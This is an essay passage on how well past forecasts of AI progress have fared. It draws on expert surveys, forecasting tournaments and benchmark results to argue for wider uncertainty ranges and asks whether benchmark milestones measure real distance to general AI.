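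In "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines" (2021), Tom Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is unlikely by 2036. In his model, anyone who puts the chance below about 5% must have expected from the beginning that the work would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. They may have good reasons for such a low estimate, but the failures since 1956 add little to those reasons.

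By design, Davidson's model excludes evidence about how close researchers seem to be to AGI. A year of major progress, such as machines learning to hold a conversation, counts the same as a year with none. Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. After the progress of 2022 to 2026, the omission probably makes them too low.

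### Forecasts that were too cautious

Moving every new forecast's date later would not reliably correct it, because some past forecasts put specific milestones much too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

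Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters more. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on several tests. The forecasters expected 12.7% by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of contest problems, but the best model scored 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) admits that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. A reader commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* noted that scores on an older language test had jumped from 7.3% to 49% within a year, so the forecasters could have known that such leaps happen.

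Specialists and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four questions on AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%. These errors did not come from a general habit of caution, because the participants were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

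### Thirty-two milestones, forecast twice

Grace's surveys of AI researchers asked about 32 milestones as well as human-level machines. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that, in the 2016 survey, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late or overdue. The respondents had correctly predicted that machines would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. Only the result for the video game Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. They had expected a machine to beat the best players by 2020, and none had when Alexander wrote. Machines were also behind schedule at folding laundry and providing telephone banking.

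The 2022 survey used the same wording, but its forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than expected, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none came later. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT met five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away. Respondents also predicted that a machine would play poker at championship level in 2027, although one had done so in 2019.

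Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. If people say "about six years" whenever a task sounds fairly hard, their forecasts will look accurate when progress takes six years but far off when it takes three months. The good result of 2016 may therefore be partly luck.

The 2016 respondents expected 15 of the milestones in 2026, and machines had reached six of these by 2022, including writing simple programs and transcribing speech. They expected machines to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, while the 2022 group expected this in 2037. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. The 2066 date now looks much too late, although a strict judge could still call the milestone open, because the full question required the machine to do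 such work routinely and to think of the theorems itself.

### The Metaculus tournament and the forecasts for 2025

Open Philanthropy funded a Metaculus tournament, with prize money, for forecasting many kinds of AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions out of 111 that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not consistently too high or too low, but forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

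The tournament forecasts were also not very accurate. They averaged 0.70 on Metaculus's score, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. A score of zero is no better than treating every value in the question's range as equally likely. Prieto found that most of the overly optimistic forecasts missed by a wide margin.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate about test results. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

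| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
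| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The software test is the only clear case where AI fell short of the forecast, and flaws in the test may partly explain why. OpenAI later audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the test. In *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole test, so the forecast score of 88% may have been unattainable.

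The revenue forecast is harder to excuse. The respondents mostly expected rapid progress and still predicted only about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth many of them assumed would have given at most $19 billion.

Errors in both directions are a reason for wider ranges, not later dates. Alexander warns that people tend to apply doubt in only one direction. Those who expect AGI to be distant think, "We don't know that it's soon, so it must be late," and those who expect it soon make the opposite mistake. If a forecaster gives even odds of AGI by 2045, someone who distrusts the forecast should take both 2030 and 2090 more seriously than the forecaster does.

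### What the better forecasts had in common

A narrow target makes a forecast easier to grade, but not necessarily more accurate. The MATH forecasts had an exact target and missed by 38 percentage points. The Angry Birds target was just as exact, and the 2022 respondents still expected machines to master the game before any other task on the list.

Forecasts that extend measured trends have a better record. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a study of 284 experts who made tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics over some 20 years. Simple rules that extended recent trends did at least as well as most of the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same in its tournament, where individuals failed to beat either a rule that extended the trend or one that assumed no change. The rules did well partly because many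 of the questions were about slow changes or rare events that didn't happen. Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were off partly because people did not extend the trends on existing tests.

A trend can mislead if it measures the wrong thing or if there is no good reason for it to continue. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law passes this test, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped chips improving while industrial society carried on. Kurzweil's broader law of evolution fails, since a meteor or a worse plague could have shifted its milestones by centuries or millions of years. Armstrong and colleagues also cite research in which experts did better when they designed a simple model and used its answer than when they relied on their own judgement. Kurzweil's record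 fits this pattern, because his computing trends were more reliable than his assessments of his own predictions.

A stated range helps only if it is wide enough. The 2022 respondents gave ranges and still missed eight times out of nine. Steinhardt, who had practised judging his own uncertainty, published forecasts in July 2022 for the following summer. The results fell near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for another test. He had also seen the previous year's forecasts fail, a kind of feedback that Shanteau found helpful.

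The evidence on short horizons is mixed. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Prieto found no difference in accuracy between questions that closed within a year and those that closed in about two years, but that gap is probably too small to reveal much. Neither result is a reason to trust a precise date 20 years away.

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. However, a median can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, as the Olympiad question showed.

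Picking out the right person in advance is much harder. Tetlock found that experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that in 1965 any sensible observer would have trusted the Dartmouth group, who had built computers and programs, over Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI who turned out to be closer to the truth. A good short-term record may not help either. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers was almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

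### Whether milestones measure the distance

Sceptics can accept that milestones often fall early and still think human-level machines are far away. To them, rapid progress on tests is another case of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. Tasks with clear answers that can be checked quickly and automatically make good tests, but they are also easy to train a machine on. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench consists of tidy problems with fast feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Chess is a precedent, since a machine became champion without coming much closer to general intelligence.

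Prieto's results partly support the sceptics, because test scores rose faster than forecast while most of the other measures rose more slowly. But he doubts some of those measures himself. The computing questions, for example, included rankings of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. AI companies' revenue, which is better evidence of usefulness, grew almost fivefold in 2025. But customers will pay for a tool that makes an employee faster, so high revenue doesn't prove that the tool could do the employee's job.

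The two sides may expect similar test scores, so more scores won't settle the disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of the forecasters Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expected it to take decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think the tests reveal.

Long, untidy projects would be a better guide than test scores. Outsiders could choose a set of real projects after a model was finished, so that its developers could not have trained it for them. Each project would last several months and include unclear instructions, changes of plan and other people's mistakes. If test scores kept rising for years while machines finished hardly any more of these projects without help, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. If the share finished rose about as fast as the scores, it would be hard to argue that the tests measured something unrelated to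 general ability. Employment would also be evidence, because a machine that could do whole jobs should eventually replace people in large numbers unless laws or customers prevented it.

The questions also have to be ones on which the two sides disagree substantially. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. A "yes" would favour the specialists by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. A question to which one side gave 20% and the other 70% would be far more useful, since a "yes" would favour the second side by 3.5 to 1 and a "no" would favour the first by about 2.7 to 1.
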